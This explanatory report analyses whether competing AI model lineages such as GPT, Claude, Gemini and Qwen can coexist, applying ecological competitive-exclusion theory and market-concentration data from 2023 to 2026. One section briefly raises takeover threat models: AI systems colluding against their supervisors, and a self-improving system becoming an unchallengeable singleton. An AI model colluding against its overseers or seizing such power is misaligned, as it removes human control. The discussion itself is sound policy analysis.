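# What AI markets from 2023 to 2026 show about whether competing AI lineages can coexist

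## What is an AI lineage, and why does it matter whether several survive?

An AI lineage is a series of large AI models in which each release builds on the previous one, or at least comes from the same developer. GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen are lineages, while a single release, such as GPT-5, is a model. Most of these models are large language models, which are programs that learn from very large collections of text and then produce text, computer code and, increasingly, sequences of actions on a computer. Developers sell access to them through chat applications such as ChatGPT and through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other companies' software send requests to a model for a fee based on how much text goes in and comes out.

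Since early 2023, about ten lineages have competed for users, programmers and computing power. Under the ecological principle of competitive exclusion, two populations cannot both persist indefinitely if the same resource limits them in the same way. Whether anything similar applies to AI models is an open question. People care about it mostly because they think AI systems may later become capable enough that the number of independent ones affects who holds power.

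### The competitors

In a closed lineage, the developer keeps the model on servers it owns or rents, and customers see only the model's output. OpenAI makes GPT, the lineage behind ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded, makes Claude, and Google makes Gemini. Grok began at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and has belonged to SpaceX since the two companies combined in February 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

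An AI model consists of a huge file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a much shorter program that combines them with the user's input. Training adjusts the weights, which hold nearly everything the model has learned. In an open-weight lineage, the developer publishes the file of weights. Anyone who downloads it can run the model without going through the developer, train it further on other data, or merge it with a related model. The adapted version is called a derivative. A licence may forbid some uses, but the developer cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded.

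Not everyone can run every open model. In October 2026 the French company Mistral released the weights of a model with about a trillion parameters (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). At one byte per parameter, the weights take up about a terabyte, and running the model at a useful speed requires a server full of specialised chips. Other open models are small enough to run on a phone. Open weights are also not the same as open source in the usual sense. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the account of the training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Outsiders can alter these models but lack the information to rebuild them.

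The best-known open-weight lineages are Meta's Llama, Mistral's models, and three from China: Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models, and Moonshot AI's Kimi. OpenAI also has open-weight models, called gpt-oss. They belong to the same lineage as GPT because they share a developer, but it makes sense to list them separately because people can keep running and modifying copies of them whatever OpenAI does next.

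The words "open" and "closed" describe individual releases better than they describe lineages. Alibaba built Qwen's reputation on downloadable models, but Qwen4-Max, launched on 16 November 2026, is available only through an API (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026). Conversely, xAI published the weights of some early Grok models.

The distinction matters when a developer retires a model. OpenAI scheduled the API shutdown of GPT-5 and o3 for 11 December 2026. Fine-tuned versions, which customers paid to adapt to their own work, stop working the same day, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). Derivatives of downloaded Qwen or Kimi models have no such shutdown date.

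### Four things to count

"Who is winning?" has at least four answers, depending on whether one counts models, lineages, developers, or products that run on another company's model. The coding tool Cursor illustrates how those answers can differ.

Cursor is an editor in which programmers write software with AI. It became popular partly because it was neutral among suppliers. *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models* (The Indian Express, 2026) describes how users could choose which company's model did the work. The options have included models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, along with Composer, which Cursor's own team trained. In March 2026 the investor Tunguz put Cursor's daily users at over a million. SpaceX agreed in June to buy Cursor's maker, Anysphere, for $60 billion, closed the deal on 14 August, and renamed the tool Grok Build at the start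 of December.

If the unit is the product, Cursor's rivals are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Microsoft's GitHub Copilot and Google's Jules. A programmer who switches from Claude Code to Cursor then counts as a loss for Anthropic's product, even if she keeps using the same Claude model in Cursor.

Counting by lineage shows which models people use within a product that offers several. Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, said in August 2026 that OpenAI's models served about 5% of user traffic, while Claude served a large share. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout* gives no figure for Claude. This suggests that Claude was well ahead of GPT inside Cursor. But Truell had a reason to give a low figure, because OpenAI had just announced that it would withdraw its models and he wanted to reassure customers. Programmers who prefer GPT may also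 use Codex instead, and Cursor's traffic figures would not include them.

Cursor's Composer 2 makes AI lineages harder to count. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that users noticed traces of Kimi in the model when it came out in March 2026, and that Cursor then confirmed it had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor's engineers trained that finished general-purpose model further on material close to the programming work they wanted from it, then applied reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. A Cursor executive said the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing used to make the final model.

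Composer 2 descends from a Kimi model, but Cursor developed it, so whether it counts as a Kimi model probably ought to depend on why one is counting. For revenue, it counts as Cursor's. Descent seems the safer guide to whether two systems are likely to share the same blind spots, although somebody who thinks that later training overwrites most of what came before would disagree, and the one-quarter figure gives that view some support. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor was training new models from scratch on SpaceX's hardware in 2026, so a later model may keep the Composer name but not descend from Kimi at all.

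A count by developer can move when no programmer has changed her habits at all. On the day the purchase closed, everyone using Composer became a user of a SpaceX model. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November. In OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) the company explained that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms of service, and it cited Musk's admission under oath that xAI had violated them. OpenAI let the deadline slip and then reversed itself on 2 December under a new agreement with stronger protections on how its models' outputs may be used, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*. Had the cutoff gone ahead, GPT would have lost most of its place in the tool because two owners had fallen out. (Programmers could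 still have connected their own OpenAI accounts.)

No individual model leads for long. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) presented the model as the best in the world for coding. Less than a year later, Anthropic had put Claude Fable 5.2 at the top of its range. GPT-5 went from launch to shutdown in sixteen months, and OpenAI recommends another GPT as its replacement. A count of models would therefore show constant extinction during the same years in which nearly every lineage survived.

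### Why the number of survivors matters

Some people who worry about very capable AI hope that many such systems will exist and check one another. One system could review another's work and report faults or deception, and two systems of unrelated design seem less likely to collude against the people supervising them. Humans might also be able to tip the balance in a conflict between two systems far more capable than themselves, even if they could not defeat one on their own.

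More systems also means more chances for one to go wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five systems had an independent one-in-ten chance of turning out dangerous. The chance that all five are dangerous would be only one in 100,000, but the chance that at least one is dangerous would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The hope that several lineages are safer than one therefore depends on the sound systems being able to contain a dangerous one. It depends just as much on the risks being independent, since five lineages with a common flaw would tend to fail together.

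Others expect a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that no rival can effectively challenge. In the usual account, a developer builds an AI system good enough at AI research to improve its successor, then uses that successor to make the next improvement, and its lead compounds until the others can no longer compete. The agency at the top might be the AI system, or the company or government that controls it.

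Both camps can find support in today's market. In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, argued that the "doomer narratives" had failed. His post, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), pointed out that the leading models had similar scores, that companies kept overtaking one another, and that models were specialising. He counted five major American companies at the frontier, but added that this could change, as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quoted. The technology writer Naam, in *Common AI Narratives are Wrong (Video and Part 1)*, also expects AI to stay plural and fiercely competitive. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) reported that by April 2026 the lead had passed from OpenAI to Google and then to Anthropic, and said there might never be a final winner.

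Sacks's inference about overtaking is sound. If one company's model had begun to improve itself rapidly by August 2025, the others should not have been able to catch up, and they did. But this doesn't show that a take-off won't happen later, which is what the people he was answering were worried about. They can read the same market differently, because few companies train frontier models, and SpaceX absorbed one of them and a major distributor of the others' models within a single year. On 1 September 2026, the four highest-scoring models on one widely used index were all closed, and the best open models were roughly four months behind by Mozilla's estimate. That gap is small at the current pace but might be large if research sped up.

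People who fear an all-powerful owner should count developers, while those who hope AI systems will catch each other's errors should count lineages, since a hundred products might all run on just three. Diplomats and foreign-policy analysts often count countries instead. Chatham House, for example, foresees a "multipolar" AI industry in which more states have competitive AI sectors of their own. Those sectors could still run largely on derivatives of one or two open-weight lineages.

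### From early 2023 to late 2026

In early 2023 ChatGPT had almost the entire market for general-purpose chatbots. The table lists first releases, some later landmarks and the main changes of ownership.

| Date | Releases and events |
|---|---|
| Nov 2022 | ChatGPT |
| Feb–Mar 2023 | LLaMA (the first Llama); GPT-4; Claude |
| Aug–Dec 2023 | Qwen-7B; Mistral 7B; the Kimi chatbot; DeepSeek's first models; Grok; Gemini |
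| 2024 | Claude 3 (Mar); Llama 3 (Apr); DeepSeek-V3 (Dec) |
| Jan–Jul 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (Jan); Llama 4 (Apr); Kimi K2 (Jul) |
| Aug–Nov 2025 | gpt-oss and GPT-5 (Aug); Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov) |
| Jan–Apr 2026 | Kimi K2.5 (Jan); SpaceX and xAI combine (Feb); Composer 2 (Mar); GPT-5.5 (Apr) |
| Aug–Oct 2026 | SpaceX completes its purchase of Cursor (Aug); weights of Mistral Large 4 (Oct) |
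| Nov 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (9 Nov); Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon (10–18 Nov); Qwen4-Max (16 Nov); GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (17 Nov) |
| Dec 2026 | OpenAI and SpaceX agree to keep GPT in Grok Build (2 Dec) |

This record raises two questions. The first is whether it points toward one dominant lineage or a lasting division of the market among several. Counting the lineages that still publish models doesn't settle this, because a lineage in slow decline keeps publishing for some time. Coexistence is stable if a lineage that has become rare tends to recover. Distinguishing that from mere survival so far requires measuring market concentration and checking which lineages gain when another loses share.

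The second question is how far the answer applies beyond the market of 2023 to 2026. In that market, people and companies chose the models, paid for them, and could switch to others. The hopes and fears about a balance of power concern a different situation, in which AI systems build, copy and deploy one another and customers' choices may no longer determine which systems persist.

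## Which patterns would tell lasting coexistence from slow exclusion?

Ecologists have argued over a version of this problem for about a century, when they ask whether similar species living side by side will keep coexisting or whether one is slowly crowding out the rest. Their theory can also apply to competitors that aren't alive. *Species competition* (Hernández-García, López and colleagues, 2009) gives rival technologies in a market as one example of the competition it models.

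### The exclusion principle

Hardin (1960), in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, states the rule as "Complete competitors cannot coexist" and admits that all four words are ambiguous. If two populations that don't interbreed do the same thing in the same place, and one multiplies at least slightly faster, the faster one eventually displaces the other completely. Hardin thinks one population always multiplies faster in practice, because no two real processes run at exactly the same rate. Many biologists call the rule Gause's principle, after the Russian ecologist Georgii Gause, though Gause credited it to Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra.

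Hardin illustrates the principle with a savings bank that has two depositors, one earning 2% interest and the other 2.01%. Whenever their combined balance reaches two million dollars, the bank takes one million, from each in proportion to his balance. Eventually the second depositor has all the money. The reasoning is correct, but the principle doesn't predict how long this takes. At those rates, the second depositor would need about 22,000 years to go from half the money to 90% of it.

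It also rests on strong assumptions. Armstrong and McGehee (1980), in *Competitive Exclusion*, list the ones behind Volterra's original proof: population size is the only thing about a competitor that matters, competitors affect one another only through the resource, the resource and the space are uniform, and the interaction doesn't change over time or involve delays. Most of these don't hold in the market for AI models. Customers want different things, some suppliers don't sell in some countries, and developers change their products every few months. Even the assumption that competitors "don't interbreed" is doubtful when Cursor can build Composer 2 on a Kimi model.

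With several resources, the classical result is that the number of consumer species living at constant population sizes cannot exceed the number of resources (Wang and Liu, 2018, *Overcome Competitive Exclusion in Ecosystems*). In the one-resource case, a population holds steady only at the resource level where its births balance its deaths. A second species will almost always need a different level, and the resource can't be at both. For AI lineages, it is hard to say how many separate resources there are. Programmers' spending and casual chat users' attention might count as two, or both might depend on who has the most computing power.

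Hardin insists that evidence alone cannot refute the competitive exclusion principle. If two similar species go on living together, someone who accepts the principle concludes that they must differ in some way nobody has noticed yet. Hardin defends this as a reasonable way to do research, since it sends people looking for the difference. But it would be circular to infer that several AI lineages each have a niche just because they have survived, so the niches need separate evidence.

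### Hutchinson's plankton

A year after Hardin's article, *The Paradox of the Plankton* (Hutchinson, 1961) described a case where the principle seemed false. Dozens of species of phytoplankton, the microscopic algae that drift in open water, can share one well-mixed layer of a lake. They all need light, carbon dioxide, nitrogen, phosphorus and much the same minerals. In summer those nutrients run very short, so competition should be severe and one species should displace the others.

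Hutchinson's main explanation compares how long exclusion would take under constant conditions with how long conditions stay constant. If exclusion is much quicker, one species wins before conditions change. If the two times are similar, conditions change before any species can exclude the others. If exclusion is much slower, as with birds and mammals that live through many seasons, it still happens, and the winner has to cope with the whole range of conditions.

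The same comparison is useful for AI if we replace the seasons with the time between changes of leader. If customers switch within weeks and each lead lasts for months, each new leader should take over the market in turn. If switching takes about as long as a lead lasts, several lineages could persist without the market ever settling. If customers sign contracts that outlast many changes of leader, the lineage that is best on average should slowly displace the others.

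Hutchinson didn't think constant change fully explained coexistence. A community that never settles should lose species by accident, yet sediments show that certain diatoms (algae with glassy shells) remained common together for centuries or millennia. He therefore considered other mechanisms. A predator might limit one competitor and not another. One alga might need vitamins that a less efficient alga leaks into the water, so eliminating that competitor would harm it too. In lakes, some species may live mostly on the bottom and enter the open water only temporarily, so open-water samples would be misleading about where they compete.

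### A worked example

The standard model of two competitors, which Lotka and Volterra developed independently, has one equation for each. Let N₁ and N₂ be the sizes of the two populations, which could stand for the daily usage of two lineages:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ [1 − (N₁ + α₁₂N₂)/K₁]

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ [1 − (N₂ + α₂₁N₁)/K₂]

Here r is how fast a population grows when it has plenty of room, and K, the carrying capacity, is the size it would reach alone. The competition coefficient α₁₂ measures how much a unit of population 2 holds back population 1, compared with a unit of population 1. It is 0 if population 2 has no effect on population 1, and 1 if a unit of either population holds back population 1 equally. Both populations persist, whatever their starting sizes, if α₁₂ is less than K₁/K₂ and α₂₁ is less than K₂/K₁.

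Suppose the stronger lineage has a carrying capacity of 1, the weaker one 0.8, and both competition coefficients are 0.6. Growth stops when N₁ + 0.6N₂ = 1 and N₂ + 0.6N₁ = 0.8, which gives N₁ = 0.8125 and N₂ = 0.3125, or about 72% and 28% of the total. If the two products become more alike and both coefficients rise to 0.9, the weaker lineage dies out, because it survives only if the coefficient is below K₂/K₁ = 0.8. The growth rates r₁ and r₂ affect how long this takes, but not which lineage survives.

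Just inside the limit, with coefficients of 0.79, both lineages persist, but with shares of about 97% and 3%. So a lineage can persist permanently with a tiny share, and on any single day it will look the same as a lineage that is passing through 3% on its way to zero.

The limit also depends on how evenly matched the competitors are. If the weaker lineage had a capacity of 0.98 instead of 0.8, the two could coexist with any coefficient below 0.98. Chesson's *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity* calls mechanisms "equalizing" if they narrow the gap in average performance, and "stabilizing" if they make each species limit itself more than it limits others. Only stabilizing mechanisms can make coexistence stable, but more evenly matched competitors need less stabilization. If the leading AI models are close in quality, fairly slight specialisation might be enough to keep several lineages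 going.

When both coefficients exceed their limits, say at 1.3 each, the starting sizes decide the winner, and a weaker lineage with a big enough head start can exclude a stronger one. Something like this could happen if each new customer makes a product more attractive to the next. In Thomas Park's flour-beetle experiments, which Hardin describes, one species always eliminated the other, but under some conditions the winner varied. A single market that ended with one winner would therefore be weak evidence that the winner was better.

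### Can a rare lineage grow?

Ecologists can test for coexistence without waiting to see whether a species dies out, by making one species rare, leaving the others at their usual numbers, and checking whether it increases. In the example with coefficients of 0.6, the weaker lineage grows when rare at r₂(1 − 0.6/0.8), a quarter of its maximum rate. With coefficients of 0.9, the same formula gives −0.125r₂, so it shrinks. Siepielski and McPeek (2010), in *On the evidence for species coexistence*, regard this ability to increase from rarity as the fundamental evidence for coexistence, whatever the mechanism. They also found that ecologists had rarely run the critical tests, even though most assumed coexistence.

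To show lasting coexistence, every competitor has to be able to grow when it is rare. A newcomer that grows from 1% of the market has shown that it can do this, but so would a lineage that is about to replace all the others. The two cases differ in whether the older lineages recover once they become rare.

Observers who can't make a lineage rare can instead compare its growth rates at different market shares. Adler, HilleRisLambers and Levine (2007), in *A niche for neutrality*, plot a species' growth per individual against its share of the community. If the species limits itself more than it limits others, the line slopes downward, because the species grows fast when rare and slows as it becomes common. If the line is flat, being rare gives the species no growth advantage. The difference between species' growth rates when none has this advantage measures how unequal they are.

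Their examples use a model of annual plants. In the first, two species have fecundities (roughly, offspring per plant) of 8.1 and 11.9, and a competitor of the other species does 55% as much harm as one of the same species. The weaker species increases by about 16% a year when rare, so both persist. If the fecundities are 7.2 and 12.8 instead, the weaker species declines by about 4% a year. It also declines by about 4% a year in a third pair, which has fecundities of 9.8 and 10.2 and no niche differences. A slow decline could therefore mean either that a lineage is badly outclassed but has a good niche, or that it is nearly equal but has no niche. Better models would help the first lineage, while the second might need only a modest specialty.

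Passing the test isn't quite proof of coexistence either. Armstrong and McGehee caution that two species may each be able to invade the other and still not persist together. *Transient Dynamics Limit the Effectiveness of Keystone Predation in Bringing about Coexistence* (Noonburg and Abrams, 2005) analyses predator-and-prey models. In many of them, each prey species could invade and the equations allowed a stable mixture, but one species' arrival often made the other crash to numbers so low that a real population would probably have died out. A company can fail the same way if it runs out of money before its market share recovers.

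A finding of coexistence or exclusion can also depend on the choice of equations. Armitage, in *To remain modern, the coexistence program requires modern statistical rigor*, reanalysed a field study of annual plants and found that its conclusions were very sensitive to slight changes in the form of the model. The field study used controlled experiments, which nobody has for AI lineages.

Noisy market data make growth from rarity look more common than it is. If a survey happens to undercount a lineage in March, the lineage will probably seem to recover in April even if nothing has changed. Subsidy is probably a worse problem. As long as a rich parent company keeps funding new releases of an unpopular model, the lineage would keep coming back, even with no niche to support it. *Phenomenology and Dynamics of Competitive Ecosystems Beyond the Niche-Neutral Regimes* (Leibovich, Rothschild and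 colleagues, 2022) describes much the same effect in a model where individuals of every species keep arriving on an island from a mainland, at a rate that doesn't depend on how well the species is doing there. With enough arrivals, every species stays present even under fairly strong competition.

### How long exclusion takes

Suppose the continuously compounded growth rate of one lineage exceeds that of its only competitor by a constant s per year. The ratio of the faster lineage's share to the slower one's then grows as e^(st). Going from 50:50 to 90:10 raises that ratio from 1 to 9, which takes (ln 9)/s years, or about 2.2/s.

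| Relative advantage, s per year | Years from 50:50 to 90:10 | Split after four years, from 50:50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 98:2 |
| 0.55 | 4 | 90:10 |
| 0.25 | 8.8 | 73:27 |
| 0.05 | 44 | 55:45 |

The record from early 2023 to late 2026 covers a little under four years. If two lineages started level and were still close to level at the end, that would be evidence against a steady advantage of 0.5 or more. It would be only very weak evidence against an advantage of 0.05, which would still be enough to reduce one lineage to a small share within a working lifetime. Many usage estimates are probably too rough to distinguish 55% from 50%.

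ChatGPT started with almost all of the AI market. A better newcomer that starts at 1%, with an advantage of 1 per year, needs ln 99 years, or about 4.6, to draw even. An incumbent that has been losing share from the start can therefore still be well ahead after four years.

Advantages also shift between lineages, which slows exclusion but does not necessarily prevent it. If two lineages alternate in the lead every six months, each with an advantage of 1 while it leads, the split can move from 50:50 to 62:38 and back for as long as the turns stay equal. If one of them leads for seven months of every twelve, its average advantage is about 0.17, and it reaches 90:10 in roughly 13 years.

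Under special conditions, fluctuations can sustain coexistence rather than only delay exclusion. Armstrong and McGehee simulated two predators living on one kind of prey. The first could survive at a lower density of prey than the second, so in steady conditions it would have won. But its numbers rose and fell in cycles, and over each cycle the prey was abundant enough on average for the second predator to survive. Customers who turn to a second supplier whenever the first runs short of computing power might support a weaker AI lineage in a similar way.

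Chance is another reason to distrust short records. *Species clustering in competitive Lotka-Volterra models*, by Pigolotti, López and Hernández-García, shows that when every species competes equally with every other, small differences in quality leave only one survivor. If all are equally good, any mixture can persist, because competition doesn't push the shares in any direction. The shares then wander by chance. In nature, the wandering comes from random births and deaths, which nearly cancel out in a large population. Hutchinson estimated that a billion algae in a small lake would take over a million years to reach even a 1% risk of dying out by chance.

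The independent choices of hundreds of millions of customers would cancel out in the same way. But some accidents, such as a bad release or a quarrel with a distributor, move many customers at once. If a coin toss every six months decided which of two equally good lineages had an advantage of 1 per year until the next toss, then after four years one of them would have at least 88% of the market in 29% of cases. Anyone looking at the share chart in those cases would probably think the better lineage had won.

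The AI market has run only once, and outcomes can vary widely even when the rules stay the same. Stevenson (2022), in *Competitive Exclusion in an Artificial Foraging Ecosystem*, simulated two species that foraged for the same food on a small grid and bred at different rates. In constant conditions the faster breeder always won, after an average of about 650 generations in one pairing and 1,220 in another. When the simulation included summers and winters, runs that differed only in their random numbers ranged from exclusion within one season to coexistence for more than a million generations.

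### Losing share while growing

A lineage can lose market share for years while its usage and revenue rise, because the whole market is growing.

Suppose two lineages each have 50 units of usage, the market doubles every year, and one lineage has a relative advantage of 0.5. The other lineage's usage grows from 50 to 76, 108, 146 and then 191 units by the fourth year. Its developer could truthfully announce record usage every year, even though its share has fallen from 50% to 12%. If the market then stopped growing while the disadvantage stayed the same, its usage would drop by 36% the next year. More generally, a losing lineage's usage keeps growing as long as the market's growth rate is higher than the rival's advantage.

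Gause's laboratory cultures followed a similar course when he put two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled animal, together with a limited supply of bacteria to eat. In the data reproduced on the Thwink website's page *Competitive Exclusion Principle*, both species did well for four days, while there was food to spare, and then one of them dwindled to extinction in 17 days. Someone who had stopped counting on the fourth day would have reported two thriving populations. How close AI is to a similar turning point depends on how long the market keeps growing, which a later section discusses.

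### Measuring concentration

Economists often summarise market shares with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the effective number of lineages, the number of equal-sized competitors that would produce the same HHI. With shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the HHI is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000, and the effective number is about 3.3. The 72:28 split in the worked example has an effective number of about 1.7.

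The HHI depends on the sizes of the market shares, not on which lineage holds them. If the lineage with 40% and the one with 10% trade places, the HHI stays the same, so a steady HHI is compatible with a change of leader. It can also hide a division by task. Suppose lineage A has all the coding work and lineage B has all the writing work, and the two markets are equal in size. The effective number is 2 overall but only 1 in each market. If A and B instead split both markets evenly, the effective number is 2 overall and in each market. Customers can choose between suppliers only in the second case, but in the first case each lineage has a niche to protect it.

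### Four hypotheses

The table sets out what each of four accounts of the AI market would lead one to expect.

| Hypothesis | Shares | Turnover at the top | Recovery from rarity | Specialisation by task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion under way | One lineage keeps gaining, and the effective number falls towards 1 | Little, once the eventual winner is ahead | Small lineages go on losing share | Weak or shrinking, as the winner takes over one task after another |
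| Stable partitioning | Shares return to their usual levels after a shock | The overall leader may change, but leaders within tasks mostly don't | Each lineage regains lost share, starting in its own niche | Strong and lasting |
| Serial replacement | Concentrated at most times, around a different lineage each time | Frequent, and old leaders don't come back | Newcomers rise from rarity, and displaced leaders don't | Weak, as each new leader takes over most tasks |
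| Drift among near-equals | Shares wander without a usual level to return to | Frequent and irregular, with small gaps in quality | As likely to shrink as to grow, relative to the others | Slight and short-lived |

Several of the most quotable facts about the market fit more than one hypothesis. Nearly every lineage has survived since 2023, but four years is short enough for that to happen under all four hypotheses if competitive advantages are small enough. Frequent changes of leader fit both serial replacement and drift. They also fit partitioning if the overall ranking combines scores on many tasks and the weights keep changing.

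Rising concentration can result from exclusion, but also from a wave of replacement that is only partly complete, a run of luck, or partitioning. For example, if spending on coding grows faster than spending on anything else, the lineage that specialises in coding gains overall share without taking any customers from the others.

A single comeback is ambiguous evidence of coexistence, because under drift about half of all small lineages gain share in any given period. The evidence is stronger if the same lineage comes back several times, if other lineages also come back, and if each comeback starts in the task where that lineage was already strongest.

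The distribution of market shares on a single date helps even less. Biologists spent years trying to settle a similar dispute by counting how many species were common and how many were rare. Adler and colleagues report that all sides came to agree that models with niches and models without them could produce very similar counts. Finding a few large AI lineages and many small ones would be just as uninformative. To choose between the rows, we need each lineage's growth rate within each task, both when its share was high and when it was low.

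## Have usage shares concentrated or spread out?

Use of consumer chatbots has spread out since early 2025. The longest consistent record, which counts website visits, shows the effective number of competitors rising from about 1.3 in January 2025 to 2.6 in April 2026 and barely changing since. Other ways of counting the same products give figures from 1.5 to 4.3. The evidence on business spending is less reliable, since two investors' surveys rank different companies first.

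### Visits to chatbot websites

Similarweb estimates traffic to websites, including chatbot sites such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Android Central's *Battle of Gen AI* (2026) gives Similarweb's figures for January 2025, when ChatGPT had 86.7% of visits to chatbot sites and Gemini had 5.7%. Those two shares alone put the HHI at about 7,550.

Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) uses Similarweb's estimates to track the shares of seven assistants from February 2025 to October 2026. The HHI and the effective number in the table are calculated from those shares. "Other four" means DeepSeek, Grok, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot.

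| Month | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Other four | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2025 | 76.5% | 5.6% | 1.4% | 16.6% | 6,040 | 1.7 |
| May 2025 | 79.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 12.0% | 6,350 | 1.6 |
| Oct 2025 | 73.1% | 14.0% | 2.3% | 10.5% | 5,580 | 1.8 |
| Jan 2026 | 64.5% | 23.3% | 2.3% | 9.9% | 4,740 | 2.1 |
| Apr 2026 | 54.7% | 27.4% | 8.2% | 9.7% | 3,840 | 2.6 |
| Jul 2026 | 55.3% | 27.3% | 9.8% | 7.5% | 3,920 | 2.6 |
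| Oct 2026 | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% | 6.9% | 3,970 | 2.5 |

ChatGPT's first big loss of share came in early 2025, mostly to DeepSeek, which reached 12.1% in February, just after releasing R1. By May, DeepSeek had lost about half of that share and ChatGPT had recovered a little. ChatGPT's longer decline began in the autumn. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) puts ChatGPT's share at about 76% in June 2025 and 53% in May 2026. It attributes only around 7 of the 23 lost points to Claude's growth; Gemini took most of the rest.

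ChatGPT then regained some ground. PPC Land (2026) reports a Similarweb figure of 52.7% for late May 2026, compared with 56.6% in the table. The two aren't quite comparable because Similarweb's own shares include an "Other" category, but that category is only about 1% of visits, and Momentic's figure for May, which excludes it, is 53.7%. Most of the difference is therefore a real recovery. El Destape's *¿ChatGPT o Gemini?* (2026) gives another set of Similarweb shares, in which ChatGPT had 56.4% in September.

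ChatGPT lost share between October 2025 and October 2026 because its visits hardly changed while the market grew. It received between 5.35 and 6.17 billion visits a month from July 2025 to October 2026. The seven assistants' combined monthly visits grew from 8.43 billion in October 2025 to 10.68 billion a year later, and Gemini and Claude together gained slightly more than that whole increase.

The market then stopped growing for a while, with combined visits staying between 9.8 and 10.4 billion a month from March to September 2026. The competition began to look more like that between Gause's *Paramecium* once the spare food had gone. Between May and October, ChatGPT gained 483 million monthly visits and Claude gained 301 million, while the other five assistants each lost visits, for a combined loss of 467 million. These totals don't show whether people switched from one assistant to another.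 Some of the missing visitors may have moved to an app or stopped using chatbots.

Usage spread out almost entirely among the leaders. The three largest assistants had 94% of visits in February 2025, when DeepSeek was second, and 93% in October 2026, but they divided those visits more evenly. Between October 2025 and October 2026, Grok, Perplexity and Copilot all lost share even as concentration (HHI) fell from 5,580 to 3,970, which is discouraging for anyone hoping for many independent lineages.

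Two of the seven, Copilot and Perplexity, aren't lineages. Copilot runs on models from OpenAI and Microsoft, and Perplexity sends its users' questions to other companies' models. Counting all of Copilot's visits as GPT's would raise the October HHI only from 3,970 to about 4,050. How Copilot is classified would matter a lot if the count included Windows and Office, where most Copilot use takes place.

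ChatGPT leads in the United States and in 16 of the 18 other countries that Momentic lists, so the worldwide HHI conceals little division of countries among lineages. The HHI is higher within the United States (about 4,460) and the United Kingdom (about 5,030) than worldwide. Gemini is narrowly ahead in Italy. DeepSeek has 73.2% in China and 32.1% in Russia, but the Chinese figure is misleading because the count leaves out Doubao and other Chinese assistants that are larger there. Adding them would reduce the worldwide shares of all seven.

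### Apps, prompts and people

Website visits leave out much of what people do with these products. The World Bank, which uses the same kind of data, says web traffic misses API calls, mobile apps and business deployments, but still considers it the most timely and detailed proxy for consumer use. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, found that ChatGPT's web traffic grew about 1.5-fold between November 2024 and November 2025, while its weekly users roughly tripled. Epoch AI suggests that people were moving to the app. ChatGPT use could therefore have grown a good deal in 2026 even though its web traffic was flat.

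Adding app use makes the market look much more concentrated. Graphite's *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think* (2026) combines Similarweb's estimates of web visits and app sessions for five assistants, and puts ChatGPT's share at 89.4% in the last quarter of 2025. Graphite later added DeepSeek. *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026) reports updated shares of 81.4% for ChatGPT, 6.8% for Claude and 5% for Gemini in July to September 2026.

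ChatGPT is losing share on this measure too, but more slowly. According to Search Engine Journal's *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* (2026), total sessions rose 37% in the year to September 2026, while ChatGPT's rose 24% and accounted for 58.9% of the total increase. These figures imply that ChatGPT had about 91% of sessions a year earlier.

Figures from Apptopia, a mobile data company, are very different. Fortune used them to report that ChatGPT's share of the app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in January 2026, while Gemini rose from 14.7% to 25.2% and Grok from 1.6% to 15.2%. The two companies were probably counting different things, because ChatGPT is unlikely to have gone from about 90% of sessions, most of them in apps, to 45% of the app market in a few weeks.

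Other researchers count prompts or people. Comscore, an audience-measurement company, tracks a panel of 500,000 to a million volunteers. Digiday's *Comscore data shows how AI discovery is splintering beyond ChatGPT* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's share of the panel's prompts fell from 70% in January 2026 to 50% in June, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30% and Claude's from 2% to 11%. Pew Research Center asked American adults in February which chatbots they ever use. Its *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that 44% named ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot, 14% Meta AI and 6% Claude.

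| Source of the data | What it counts | Date | ChatGPT's share | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Chatbots that US adults ever use | Feb 2026 | 38% of all answers | 4.3 |
| Apptopia | App market share | Jan 2026 | 45% | 3.2–3.4 |
| Comscore | Prompts by panel members | Jun 2026 | 50% | 2.8 |
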